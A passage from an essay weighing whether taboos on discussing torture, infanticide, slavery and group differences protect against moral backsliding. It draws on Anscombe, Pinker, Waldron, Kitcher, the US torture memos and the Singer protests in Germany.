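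Their figures nevertheless allow a rough count of missing papers, which the surveys don't. If the dependent universities produced papers at a steady rate, a fall of 2.5 points comes to about 45 papers in 18 months. Some of these were probably written in different words, like the studies of "women at risk". Economists at other universities may have written others, since the total number of papers using the flagged words in this way was higher in 2025 than in the years before 2024. The rest are studies nobody carried out.

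## Taboos that guard against moral backsliding

The economists who seem to have dropped certain subjects in 2025 were probably afraid of the government. Other people want a subject closed because they fear what their society might become if it were openly debated. They may believe, for instance, that a country is more likely to torture prisoners if its professors debate when to do so.

What they fear is backsliding, the weakening or loss of a moral commitment that a society had already reached. They can argue as follows:

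1. Some moral commitments hold partly because everyone knows that they are not up for debate.
2. Respected people who treat such a commitment as an open question weaken it.
3. In open debate, clever arguments for bad conclusions sometimes win.
4. Losing the commitment would be worse than failing to correct it if it is mistaken.

They conclude that people are right to punish, at least by shunning, anyone who reopens the question. Unlike defenders of a noble lie, who think the protected belief is false or groundless, people who fear backsliding usually think the belief is true, and they are often right. This gives them a better case than Frederick II had.

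Even so, people need to be very sure that a commitment is right before they protect it with a taboo. Suppose that losing a good commitment and keeping a bad one would each do 100 units of harm, and that open debate has a 5 per cent chance of destroying a commitment that is right and a 50 per cent chance of correcting one that is wrong. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the commitment is wrong, a taboo prevents an expected loss of 4.9 units (0.98 × 0.05 × 100) and causes one of 1 unit (0.02 × 0.5 × 100). If the chance is 20 per cent, the taboo prevents a loss of 4 units and causes one of 10. With these invented figures, the two losses are equal when people are about 91 per cent sure that they are right. Once the taboo is in place, they have to stay at least that sure without hearing from critics.

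### What a decent person won't consider

In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe complained that her English colleagues left open whether a court might sometimes be right to punish an innocent person to bring about good results. An article on The Conversation quotes her saying of anyone who really thinks, in advance, that executing the innocent is an open question, "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind."

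Brad Hooker called this a paradigm case of begging the question. Lovibond (2004), in *Absolute Prohibitions without Divine Promises*, answers that Anscombe was openly declining to argue. That clears her of the fallacy, but it doesn't help anyone with an honest doubt. The article on The Conversation, whose author also thinks torture is always wrong, points out that some people consider it out of a real moral concern to save innocent lives.

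Anscombe was willing to argue in public with people whose views she thought corrupt. In 1956 she opposed Oxford's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and published a pamphlet explaining why. According to Forma de Vida's *Two Cases of Moral Corruption*, she thought Truman's defenders knew that the bombs had killed innocent people and that killing the innocent is murder, but didn't see that Truman had therefore committed murder. On this reading, such people need someone to remind them what murder is, and refuting them premise by premise wouldn't correct their mistake.

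Bernard Williams was interested in what a good person doesn't think of doing. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he imagined a man discussing how to deal with business or political rivals who says that of course they could have the rivals killed, but should lay that option aside from the beginning. Most people would feel uneasy with this man even though he reached the right answer. Williams remarked that the option "should never have come into his hands to be laid aside". But he thought a good person could sometimes consider a terrible act. In his best-known example, Jim, a traveller in South America, can save nineteen captives from a firing squad by shooting a twentieth himself. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot.

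Raimond Gaita, an Australian philosopher, rejects the idea that a philosopher must follow an argument wherever it leads. If philosophy tempted him to accept something like the killing of infants, he wrote, "I would give up philosophy, fearful of what I was becoming." A second article on The Conversation quotes this with approval, but distinguishes discussing a belief from being willing to adopt it. Its author thinks people should refuse to be persuaded of some things, but that no discussion should be taboo.

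The views of Anscombe, Williams and Gaita, like Fantl's advice about misleading arguments, concern a person's own thinking, and people can live by them without silencing anyone else. A historian of assassination can also think about killing rivals all day without being tempted to do it. Anyone who wants to justify a taboo by these views has to show that one person's open question endangers other people's commitments.

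### How a public breach might weaken a norm

Steven Pinker has suggested how this could happen. In a November 2025 talk reported by The Harvard Independent, he said that moral and social norms depend on common knowledge: something is a norm because everyone knows that everyone knows it is. His example was the jokes about ethnic groups and gay people that were ordinary in his childhood and are now almost unthinkable. If someone breaks such a norm in public and nothing happens, everyone present learns that people can get away with it. Punishing the offender restores the common knowledge.

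Suppose a prison officer would refuse an order to torture a detainee, partly because he expects his colleagues to refuse, a doctor to report it and a court to convict. Then a famous professor argues on television for torturing some detainees, and keeps his job and his friends. The officer may think the argument is terrible, but he now has reason to wonder what his colleagues think, and they have reason to wonder about him. These doubts weaken the norm against torture even though the professor has persuaded nobody.

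Pinker was explaining the urge to punish, not recommending it in universities, where he thinks it is "poisonous to the collective search for the truth". His example of a mistaken panic was the fear many people once had that the claim that humans descended from apes would destroy the moral order.

Philip Tetlock and four colleagues showed in 2000 that people readily punish someone just for thinking. Participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on the hospital's other needs. Some read that he found the decision easy, and others that he made it only after much thought. People condemned Robert for choosing the money, especially after long deliberation. Even when he saved Johnny, they thought less of him if he had taken a long time. When he instead had to choose between Johnny and another sick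 child, they thought better of him for taking his time. The researchers also found signs of what they called moral cleansing, in which reading about such a choice made people keener to support a good cause, in this case organ donation.

The experiment shows that people treat some trade-offs as off limits and penalise hesitation, but not that the penalty protects children. Real administrators have to decide how much to spend on one patient when a million dollars might save several others. If the public punishes administrators for thinking carefully about this, they will either think less carefully or do it in private.

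### Torture in the United States after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans began to debate torture openly. Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor, said he opposed it, but that interrogators would use it anyway if a captured terrorist knew where a bomb was about to go off. He therefore proposed letting judges issue torture warrants, so that somebody would be accountable. His example of a suitable method was pushing a sterilised needle under the fingernails.

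Scheppele (2005), in *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"*, observes that people who imagine a ticking bomb usually admit that they would torture the terrorist. They can then no longer say that they would never torture anyone, so the discussion moves on to how serious the danger has to be. Waldron (2004), in *Torture and Positive Law*, argues that someone with enough imagination could use the same method to justify anything, including raping the prisoner or using an unsterilised needle, if enough lives were at stake.

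Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, thinks the example of the bomb assumes too much. Officials must never lie about the danger or about what the prisoner knows, judges must never extend the warrants to weaker cases, and no corps of professional torturers can emerge and look for work. He also calls the ban a legal archetype, a rule that stands for the law's wider commitment to do without brutality, so lawyers who weaken it would damage much more than the rules on interrogation. Thaler (2016), in *A Pragmatist Defence of the Ban on Torture*, compares the ban to a rule of chess, which players cannot drop without playing a different game. In his view, a country that drops the ban is likewise no longer a liberal democracy, even if its people still call it one.

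At first, public opinion changed less than these writers might have feared. Paul Gronke, Darius Rejali and colleagues reviewed American polls from 2001 to 2009 and found that a majority opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency, even when pollsters asked about an imminent attack. Majority support appeared only about six months after Barack Obama took office. In Pew Research Center polls, the share who called torturing suspected terrorists often or sometimes justified rose from 43 per cent in 2004 to 49 per cent in 2009 and 53 per cent in 2011. By then Obama had banned the CIA's methods and Bush's former vice-president, Dick Cheney, was defending them, so party loyalty probably explains the rise better than the professors' examples do.

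Practice changed much faster, in secret and without any judge ever issuing a torture warrant. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report, CIA lawyers were already discussing in November 2001 whether interrogators could defend torture as necessary to save lives. On 1 August 2002 Jay Bybee, a senior lawyer at the Justice Department, signed a memo that counted physical pain as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. That month CIA interrogators waterboarded the prisoner Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times.

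Waldron shows how poor Bybee's reasoning was. Bybee took his standard from laws on emergency medical treatment, which use severe pain, without defining it, as one sign of an illness that could damage an organ if untreated. He reversed the inference, treating pain as severe only if it matched the pain of such damage. Waldron compares the analysis to a B-minus paper by a distracted law student, but outside lawyers couldn't point out its flaws while the memorandum was secret. It leaked in June 2004, soon after the photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, and the Justice Department withdrew it within weeks. Congress banned cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment of detainees in 2005 and, in 2015, limited all agencies to the interrogation methods in the army's manual.

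So a clever bad argument did succeed, but in a closed office. A stricter taboo on discussing torture in public would not have prevented this, and might have made it harder for critics to attack the argument afterwards. Thaler notes that those who excused torture swayed very few participants in the academic debate. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, a supporter of the war on terror, had himself waterboarded in 2008 and concluded that it was torture.

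People who worry about common knowledge have a fair answer to this. In 2014 an interviewer reminded Cheney of a prisoner who had died of cold, chained to a concrete wall and naked from the waist down. According to Reason, Cheney replied, "I have no problem as long as we achieve our objective." In 2016 Donald Trump promised to bring back waterboarding and worse, and won the presidency. Politicians could evidently say such things without ruining their careers, which may make it easier to break the law in future. But the interrogators had broken the norm against torture before the politicians boasted about it. We can't tell from the polls whether Dershowitz and others who debated torture warrants contributed, because there was no comparable country where that debate didn't happen.

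### Peter Singer in Germany

Protesters in Germany shut down some of the debate over Singer's argument in *Practical Ethics* that parents and their doctors, deciding together, should sometimes be allowed to end the life of a severely disabled newborn. In June 1989 he was due to speak at a symposium in Marburg on bioengineering, ethics and mental disability, and to lecture at the University of Dortmund. After protests by disabled people's groups and others, the hosts withdrew both invitations, and the organisers then cancelled the symposium. At Saarbrücken, protesters whistled and shouted until Singer managed to start a discussion with them. A philosopher in Duisburg had to abandon a course that used the book. When Singer went to Zurich in 1991 to lecture on animals, a protester pulled off his glasses and broke them.

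The protesters were thinking of the Nazis, who had killed more than 200,000 disabled people and called it euthanasia. They also had a historical argument that debate can be the first step toward such killing. In 1920 the jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published a short book in favour of killing people whose lives they thought worthless. Ewald Meltzer, who disagreed with them and ran a home for disabled children, asked the children's parents whether they would agree to a painless death for their child. Of the 162 who answered, 119 said yes. Nazi officials later used the survey to support their own plans.

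Binding and Hoche did help make these killings thinkable among doctors. But the Nazi government kept the killings secret because it expected the public to object. After relatives became suspicious and Bishop Clemens von Galen denounced the killings from the pulpit, Hitler ordered a halt to the gassings in August 1941, though doctors went on killing patients less conspicuously. As with the CIA, the people who broke the commitment needed others not to talk about what they were doing.

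Singer, who lost three grandparents in the Holocaust, argued that he would leave the choice to parents, whereas the Nazis had given it to the state. He found it especially worrying that the protesters thought they were resisting Nazism by shouting down a speaker. Disabled protesters replied that nobody should have to debate whether their own life was worth living. That is a serious complaint, but it concerns the harm of the debate itself and would hold even if the debate never changed anyone's behaviour.

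There is little sign that the protests prevented backsliding. Killing disabled babies remained illegal in Germany, but also in Britain, the United States and Australia, where Singer lectured and published freely. In the Netherlands, prosecutors chose not to pursue doctors who had ended the lives of some newborns with very severe spina bifida, and doctors reported 22 such cases between 1997 and 2004. The Dutch policy grew out of decisions by doctors and courts, and the numbers stayed small, though some people will regard any such case as backsliding. The protests didn't keep Singer's ideas from Germans either. By Singer's account, the German translation of *Practical Ethics* sold more copies in the year after the protests began than in the five years before.

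### Manioc and other inherited rules

Another reason to leave a taboo alone is that it may contain knowledge nobody can put into words. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which Scott Alexander discusses in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019). Manioc (cassava) is a root that contains cyanide. The Tukanoan people of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and let the rest stand for two more days before baking it. The women spend about a quarter of their day on this.

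Boiling manioc root removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a woman who experimented would probably conclude that she could skip the other processing steps. Her family would seem fine for years before developing swollen necks or nerve damage, and nobody would connect these illnesses with the skipped steps. The Portuguese took manioc to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the processing methods, and chronic poisoning is still a problem in Africa. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* cites evidence from the Democratic Republic of the Congo that the poisoning impairs children's thinking even when they have no obvious disease.

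Henrich also describes Fijian women who don't eat shark while pregnant. The sharks contain chemicals that can cause birth defects, but when anthropologists pressed the women for a reason, the women decided that their babies would be born with shark skin. A clever girl who saw through this explanation might break the rule and harm her child. Alexander concludes that cultures needed ways to stop people from questioning tradition, such as the belief that anyone who doesn't conform is a witch.

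The manioc example is weaker than it looks. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, asked Darna Dufour, who did the field research that Henrich relied on, whether the last steps affect the taste. She replied that leaving the manioc to stand makes the bread taste more like sourdough, which the Tukanoans prefer. The earlier steps are the hard work, and they have the obvious benefit of removing the bitterness. So the women may have ordinary reasons for every step, though Mercier and Morin admit that people could have acquired the taste from the custom.

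Hoffman, in *Reason isn't magic*, objects that Henrich picked a case in which reasoning was bound to do badly and compared a day's thought with centuries of trial and error. He also asks whether anyone has weighed the poisoning against the hours saved and the famines avoided. Scientists found out about the cyanide by asking why people were ill, and have since developed a simpler way to remove most of it from the flour.

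Still, Henrich is right that people can follow a good rule without knowing what makes it good. *Cultural evolution* (2021) reports similar findings about Hadza hunters in Tanzania, who make bows without fully understanding the mechanics. An absolute ban on torture might be such a rule. Generations of rulers may have learned that allowing some torture leads to more, and their descendants may remember only that torture is wicked.

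But a rule's long history shows at most that it helped people survive or spread. In Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, Alexander accepts that cultural evolution is no evidence that a tradition is ethical. People ate meat because it was nourishing, whether or not it wronged the animals, and slavery lasted for thousands of years in much of the world.

The same essay has a better example for people who distrust debate. Alexander argues that by around 1900 many of the best-educated people in Britain favoured socialism, decades before the strongest arguments against central planning appeared. He thinks the less educated people who opposed socialism for the sake of king and country were closer to the truth. If he is right, careful reasoning can mislead people for a time. But Britain allowed this debate throughout and did not adopt a Soviet system, so the example supports changing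 things slowly and on a small scale, as Alexander recommends, rather than punishing socialists for speaking.

### The same argument for slavery

The most serious objection to these taboos is that people have used the same reasoning to protect terrible practices. In February 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina urged the Senate to refuse even to receive petitions against slavery. He warned that if the South yielded at all, "concession would follow concession" until it could no longer resist. He made almost the whole argument for a taboo against backsliding, claiming that slavery was good, that discussion would weaken it, and that losing it would be a catastrophe. The House of Representatives had already adopted a rule for setting such petitions aside unread, and kept versions of it until 1844. In 1856 the University of North Carolina dismissed Benjamin Hedrick, a chemistry professor,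 after he said he would vote for a presidential candidate who opposed the spread of slavery.

Angelina and Sarah Grimké, sisters from a slaveholding family, lectured against slavery in Massachusetts in 1837. An association of ministers responded with a letter condemning women who acted as public reformers. The ministers feared for what they saw as the natural order between the sexes, which women could hardly challenge in public if they were condemned for speaking there at all.

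In 1957 a British government committee recommended legalising private sexual acts between men. The judge Patrick Devlin replied in a 1959 lecture that a society depends on shared morals, that loosening them is often the first stage of its disintegration, and that ordinary people's disgust at a practice was a sign that society might not be able to tolerate it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that Devlin had no evidence for this, and compared him to the emperor Justinian, who blamed homosexuality for earthquakes. Parliament changed the law for England and Wales in 1967, and society did not disintegrate. Yet in 1988 Parliament forbade local councils to "promote" homosexuality, and many teachers stopped mentioning it. The ban lasted until 2000 in Scotland and 2003 in England and Wales.

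Calhoun and Devlin would both have put the chance that they were wrong at well under 9 per cent, so with their estimates the calculation above would have favoured keeping the taboo.

### Telling the cases apart

The taboo on defending torture mostly restrains officials and their advisers, who have power over prisoners, while the taboo on attacking slavery silenced slaves and anyone who might have spoken for them. This explains why the two taboos feel so different, and asking whom a taboo silences is a sensible first test for telling them apart.

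But it gives no clear answer where people disagree about who is vulnerable. In Singer's case, the protesters spoke for disabled people, while Singer had in mind babies in pain and parents who wanted to end that pain. Anscombe thought abortion killed innocent human beings, and many of her opponents thought banning it endangered women. Her sense of the unthinkable also extended well beyond killing. In a 1972 essay, she argued that if contraception was permissible, nobody could object to homosexual acts, and she expected readers to reject contraception for that reason.

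A second way is to protect only the moral conclusions a society has reached through open argument. This would fit the word "backsliding", since a society can only slide back from a position it has reached. Writers such as Cesare Beccaria argued against torture in the eighteenth century, and governments then abolished it. The historian John Langbein doubts that the writers deserve much of the credit. He thinks judges gave up torture because changes in the law of evidence meant they no longer needed confessions. Southern slaveholders could also claim to have held an open debate. Virginia's legislature openly discussed gradual emancipation in January 1832 and voted 73 to 58 against taking it up, but no slave, free black person or woman had a vote. A past debate can justify confidence only if the people harmed by the practice took part in it, and even then, as Joshi argues, the confidence fades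 when nobody can add new evidence.

Distinguishing between refusing to be persuaded and punishing others for asking is more useful than either of these tests, because people can do it without first knowing which commitments are right. If Calhoun had merely refused to change his mind, he would still have been wrong about slavery, but the petitioners could have gone on persuading others.

Pinker's point about common knowledge still needs an answer, since a norm may weaken if nobody reacts to a breach. But people can react without punishing the speaker. When Waldron and many other lawyers answered Dershowitz in public, interrogators could see that the legal profession still opposed torture. A public rebuttal makes opposition common knowledge, as punishment does, and also explains what is wrong with the idea. However, it can suggest that there are two respectable sides, which is what Shue feared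 about condemning torture.

### Whether an undefended commitment is more fragile

Mill thought that people who never hear a belief challenged come to hold it as a dead dogma. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire tested something close to this, using beliefs so widely shared that Americans had probably never heard anyone attack them, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. In one experiment he ran with Demetrios Papageorgis, students rated their agreement out of 15. Those who read no attack averaged about 12.6, and those who read one without preparation averaged about 6.6. Reading arguments for the belief beforehand raised the score after an attack only slightly, to about 7.4, while reading weak objections with replies to them raised it to about 10.3. McGuire compared this to vaccination, and later studies have largely supported him.

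A taboo that keeps people from hearing objections would leave them as unprepared as McGuire's first group. Another of the unquestioned beliefs he studied was that everyone should get a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis. Doctors have since abandoned that advice, so a taboo on questioning it would have protected a mistake.

Moral commitments may withstand argument better than opinions on everyday matters such as toothbrushes. Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues told 30 students a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and are glad that they did. An interviewer rebutted the students' objections one by one. Most students still condemned the pair, and several said that they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Mill had noticed the same thing. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), his attack on women's legal subordination, he complained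 that an opinion rooted in strong feelings becomes more stable when its holders lose the argument, because they conclude that their feelings must have some deeper ground. Both examples count against the claim that an undefended commitment always gives way. They also weaken the case for a taboo, since people with such firm feelings are unlikely to be talked out of them.

The ban on torture seems to be somewhere in between. Most people find torture revolting, but their revulsion can give way when they imagine a bomb in their own city. Waldron admits that philosophers have trouble defending a rule with no exceptions. Mendus (2012), in *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington*, thinks his arguments either depend on religious conviction or support only rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules with the best results. The utilitarian argument is perhaps less stirring than Anscombe's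 refusal to argue, but officials can use it against a colleague who proposes an exception, by telling him that he can't be sure the prisoner knows anything and that he won't be able to stop at one exception.

People had little practice in arguing against torture when nobody seemed to need such arguments. Waldron quotes the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1907, which described the whole subject of torture as "one of only historical interest as far as Europe is concerned". Over the following decades the secret police of several European states tortured people on a huge scale, and in the 1950s French soldiers did so in Algeria. Few of the torturers had first defended torture in public.

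## The argument that some research should not be done

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that researchers have a duty to leave certain questions alone of their own accord. This is milder than what defenders of a taboo usually want, which is for others to punish whoever breaks it. Kitcher made this argument in a 1997 article and again in his book *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001).

Kitcher began with a quarrel over *Sociobiology* (1975), in which the biologist E. O. Wilson explained social behaviour, including human behaviour, by natural selection. Critics accused Wilson of supporting reactionary policies by implying that present sex roles and inequalities are inevitable. Wilson replied that they had misread the book and that mixing politics with science was "self-righteous vigilantism". The critics quickly denied that they wanted political limits on inquiry. Kitcher, who had criticised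 human sociobiology himself, asked what they could have said if they had admitted wanting such limits.

### Kitcher's reading of Mill

Defenders of controversial research often appeal to Mill's four arguments against silencing opinions. Kitcher thinks these defenders overlook why Mill cared about discussion. In the chapter before those arguments, Mill wrote that true freedom consists in "pursuing our own good in our own way", provided that we don't prevent others from doing the same. On Kitcher's reading, Mill was thinking mainly of opinions about religion, values and the point of one's life, which people need to debate openly to decide how to live. If some research made it harder for certain people to choose and pursue a life they valued, the freedom Mill cared about most would be a reason not to do it.

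As Eigi (2012) notes in *Two Millian Arguments*, the philosopher of science Helen Longino thinks Mill meant his arguments to cover science too, and Mill's remark about Newton's physics suggests she is right. Mill also tolerated more harm than Kitcher does. He would have let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, and would have punished someone for saying so only if they said it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. So Mill would probably have rejected Kitcher's conclusion, though Kitcher could still be right that it follows from what Mill valued.

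### The argument step by step

Kitcher imagines a society in which one group lives noticeably worse than everyone else, partly because people used to believe that its members were naturally unsuited to certain roles. Most people now disown this belief in public, but traces of it remain. Some researchers want to find out whether it is true. Kitcher argues as follows:

1. If the evidence seems to support the old belief, many people will return to it. If the evidence seems to refute it, the remaining traces won't fade much further.
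2. If the old belief spreads again, the group will be worse off, because governments will cut programmes that help it and people will openly treat its members as inferior.
3. People tend to think the old belief has more evidence behind it than it really has.
4. The question is so difficult that research will probably leave it open. A careful judge would then put the chance that the belief is true at about one half.
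5. The bias is so strong that most people will treat this unclear evidence as near proof.
6. Nobody should do something that can be expected to make the worst-off people even worse off.

The argument is that researchers should leave a question alone when its two possible findings would have unequal effects and people are biased in how they read the evidence. Kitcher calls the first condition a political asymmetry and the second an epistemic asymmetry.

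Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the research settles nothing, a 10 per cent chance that it clearly supports the old belief and a 10 per cent chance that it clearly refutes it. If the public comes to accept the belief, the group suffers 10 units of harm. If people read the evidence fairly, the expected harm is 1 unit, and a clear refutation would have to do 10 units of good to offset it. But if people also treat unclear evidence as proof, the expected harm is 9 units, and a refutation would have to do 90 units of good. Kitcher thinks it would do hardly any. These figures are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on the bias, and that it doesn't depend on whether the old belief is false.

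Kitcher suspects that some research on natural differences between the sexes and between races meets these conditions. As evidence of the bias, he argues that since the skull measurers of the nineteenth century, scientists and the public have widely accepted one theory of natural inequality after another until critics painstakingly exposed its flaws. In *The Subjection of Women*, Mill had also denied that anyone could know the natural differences between the sexes while one lived under the power of the other. But he wanted more study of how circumstances shape character, and he wanted the law to stop acting on guesses about natural differences.

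Followers of Aristotle could have used similar reasoning against Galileo, and devout Victorians against Darwin. Kitcher answers that almost everyone disagreed with Galileo and Darwin, so people were biased against their conclusions. Someone who reports natural inequalities today contradicts what most academics say but, Kitcher thinks, agrees with what many powerful people privately believe.

This answer requires knowing what people privately believe. In the General Social Survey, the share of white Americans who said that Black Americans were worse off because they had less inborn ability to learn fell from about a quarter in 1977 to under a tenth four decades later. Kitcher would expect some respondents to hide their views, and some probably do. But his argument depends on most of the public being biased towards the old belief, and if he dismisses what people say in surveys, it is hard to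 see what evidence could show that most people aren't biased.

### Whether people react as Kitcher expects

Kitcher admits that his case for the harmful effects is provisional and that showing them would take a lot of sociological work. The sociologist Noah Carl argues in a 2018 paper that nobody has shown that discussing such subjects does more harm than good. The paper's abstract appears in P2P Foundation's *In Defense of Open Research on Human Capabilities*.

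In a 2013 study of 559 American adults by Jo Phelan, Bruce Link and Naumi Feldman, those who read a news story about a racial difference in genetic risk of heart attacks believed more strongly in deep differences between races than those who read that race is a social construct or read no story. This supports Kitcher's claim that findings can revive old beliefs, even findings about something as remote from social status as heart disease. But Brian Donovan and colleagues found in 2019 that pupils believed less in such differences after lessons on how much human genetic variation lies within groups. Contrary information can apparently weaken such beliefs, at least when a teacher spends time on it.

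People may also expect worse reactions than findings actually provoke. In 2023 Cory Clark, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues published two studies in which 1,865 American adults considered six sets of controversial findings from behavioural science. Participants overestimated how many other people would react in harmful ways and underestimated how many would react in helpful ones, even when they could earn money for accurate guesses. Those who overestimated the harm were more inclined to support censoring research.

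These studies compare people's guesses about others' reactions with what other people said they would do. Anyone with an ugly reaction had a reason to hide it, and participants were paid for accurate guesses, not for candid answers. Someone who thinks that people hide their prejudices, as Kitcher does, can therefore argue that the guesses were closer to the truth than the answers. A few people can also do a lot of damage if they run a government department. Still, editors and reviewers who block a paper because they fear the public's reaction are guessing too, and these studies are the best available tests of such guesses.

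In *Why Scholars Won't Research Group Differences*, Mercer, a Canadian philosopher who presides over a society for academic freedom, doubts that beliefs about groups matter much. Mercer thinks most people care about fairness and respond to the person in front of them, so findings about averages would make little difference to how they treat anyone. Employers don't always behave like this. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that American employers replied about 50 per cent more often to CVs with typically white names than to equivalent CVs with typically Black ones. This doesn't show that scientific findings influenced the employers. But Kitcher is also worried about cuts to public programmes, and the officials who plan those cuts deal with groups rather than individuals.

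### What Kitcher says about bans

Kitcher argues that governments are not entitled to ban research even when researchers ought not to do it, and he calls a ban "a further, illegitimate, step". He thinks people who already suspect the old belief is true would take the ban as a sign that officials were hiding an uncomfortable truth, and that defenders of the research could pose as heirs of Galileo. He imagines a white child asking why nobody may study racial differences and hearing that everyone knows what the research would show.

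Kitcher doubts withdrawing public money would work any better, and he says his argument can't support public discouragement either. He also suspects that publishing arguments like his own may do harm.

Other writers describe Kitcher's position differently. According to Mercer, Kitcher found the arguments for official discouragement and for a ban strong but couldn't decide whether the objections outweighed them. Mercer cites the 1997 article and a later book, *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), but not the 2001 book, where Kitcher plainly rejects both measures. In *The Ethics of Inquiry and Engagement*, the philosophers Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse attribute to Kitcher the view that such research "should be prohibited", which he rejected in 2001.

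Nobody enforces the duty Kitcher argues for, and he doesn't expect it to have much effect. He predicts that scientists drawn to these questions will deny that earlier work was shoddy or say that their own methods are better. He ends by asking people to study when open debate works and what makes it break down.

Victor (2013), in *Scientific Research and Human Rights*, wants explicit limits on research. She argues that people who would see a ban as a cover-up would see an informal convention among scientists the same way, and that only the explicit limit protects anybody. She would hold researchers to a standard similar to the one in American law on discrimination at work. Under that law, an employer's rule that disproportionately shuts out members of a minority can be illegal, even if nobody intended this, unless the business needs the rule.

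Victor is right about informal conventions, and Kitcher had already conceded the point when he gave up on public discouragement. But she describes the people who would allege a cover-up as a few people making outrageous claims. On Kitcher's account, the research is dangerous only because most people lean towards the old belief. If few people are suspicious, the research will do little harm and a ban is unnecessary. If many are, a ban will strengthen the belief it was supposed to weaken.

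The psychologist Eric Turkheimer takes a position between Kitcher's and Victor's in Cato Unbound's *Race and IQ* (2007). He thinks people who argue for innate racial differences are entitled to inquire and publish, but deserve the vigorous disapproval they often get. This is compatible with free inquiry if he means public argument, but the disapproval becomes a taboo if colleagues act on it by refusing to hire someone, and outsiders will again wonder what is being hidden.

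### Leaving the field to others

Researchers who followed Kitcher's advice would leave the subject to people who don't share their concerns. Eigi reports that Talisse and Aikin raised this objection in 2007, and that Kitcher replied that in some cases nobody else would take up the work, and that in others conscientious researchers could still criticise it. This reply weakens the duty to refrain considerably, because critics have to know the subject, and refuting a bad study often takes a better study of the same question.

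Aikin and Talisse also object that research needs long-term commitments. Several laboratories may spend years on one project, and they can't drop it every time a change in public opinion makes the results more dangerous. According to Mercer, Kitcher thinks that someone who loves one subject for its own sake could come to love another, at least if they are a newcomer who hasn't settled on a field. That possibility is much less helpful to a team that has already spent eight years collecting data.

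Eigi would rather rely on open criticism. She builds on Longino's view that data support a hypothesis only given certain background assumptions, which are hard to notice for people who all share them. For example, someone who infers from an achievement gap that a group is naturally less able may be assuming that abilities follow directly from biology and that people can't develop them much further. Colleagues with different assumptions are more likely to spot this. Kitcher gives a similar example himself. When most primatologists were men, they concentrated on aggression between male primates, and women who entered the field paid attention to a wider range of behaviour.

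Longino thinks a community of researchers produces knowledge only to the extent that it has recognised places for publishing criticism, responds to that criticism, shares standards for judging it, and treats its members as intellectual equals. If a field keeps ignoring its critics, other researchers can refuse to accept its claims as knowledge without anyone having to stop the research.

This would improve the science, but Kitcher's argument also concerns the public. Even an ideal community of researchers would sometimes have to report that the evidence is unclear, and he thinks most people would treat that as near proof of the old belief. Open criticism is also slow, while the harm to the group may be immediate. Eigi answers that researchers committed to equality can develop rival theories now, as long as they expose those theories to the same criticism.

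Longino's standards apply to egalitarian researchers too. In *Science Is Not Always “Self-Correcting”* (2016), the philosopher Nathan Cofnas complains that scholars often reject theories about group differences in intelligence on moral grounds before looking at the evidence. He favours partly genetic explanations of these differences, a view many scientists consider discredited. But a field that refused to answer its critics would fail Longino's test whichever side was right.

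### Remedies that depend on the true cause

A remedy for inequality can fail because its designers were wrong about the cause. For years, American laboratories used a formula that estimated better kidney function for Black patients than for others with the same blood test result. Many doctors explained the adjustment by saying that Black people have more muscle on average, though the evidence was weak. Researchers argued that the formula delayed Black patients' treatment and placement on transplant waiting lists, and in 2021 a national task force recommended a formula without race. If researchers had avoided the subject because it concerned a biological difference between races, Black patients would have kept waiting longer.

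This case doesn't meet Kitcher's conditions, because doctors could settle the matter by measuring kidney function directly. But it shows that he can't apply his argument to whole subjects, such as race and biology. Someone has to judge each question separately, and it may be hard to tell before the research starts whether the evidence will be clear.

Cofnas (2020), in *Research on group differences in intelligence*, argues that policies may fail if their designers wrongly assume that differences in average test scores between racial groups are entirely environmental. The full paper gives the example of Head Start, an American programme for poor preschool children. A 2012 government report found that the programme's measured effects had disappeared by third grade. Cofnas thinks that roughly $200 billion could have gone instead to programmes that taught specific skills suited to each group's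 strengths. Connor and Fuerst (2024) reprint the paper in *Studying Correlations between Genetic Variation and Test Score Gaps*, a collection that defends a partly genetic explanation of the score differences.

But governments can find out whether a programme works without knowing why groups differ. The 2012 report did this by comparing children who won a place by lottery with children who missed out. Fading test scores may also understate the benefits. In 2021 Martha Bailey, Shuqiao Sun and Brenden Timpe found that children with access to Head Start in its early years went on to get more education and were less likely to be poor as adults. A genetic cause would not show that help is pointless either. Victor points out that if scientists found a genetic cause for alcoholism, nobody should conclude that alcoholics no longer need support.

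Cofnas also thinks that truth has some value whatever its effects, and that it is unjust to assume someone is to blame for every gap between groups. Kitcher replies to the first point that people are much surer of a duty to protect those who are already badly off than of a duty to seek the truth. Research could spare innocent people from blame only if it settled the question, which Kitcher thinks unlikely.

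The paper caused a long dispute. According to Times Higher Education's *Philosophers clash over race science paper* (2020), the philosopher Mark Alfano launched a petition asking the journal's leaders to retract the paper, apologise or resign. In *More Than Provocative, Less Than Scientific*, Larsen, De Cruz, Alfano and six other academics argue that the paper wrongly presents races as biologically distinct populations. They also argue that nobody is suppressing such research, since journals publish it regularly, and that most scientists spend their limited time on more promising questions.

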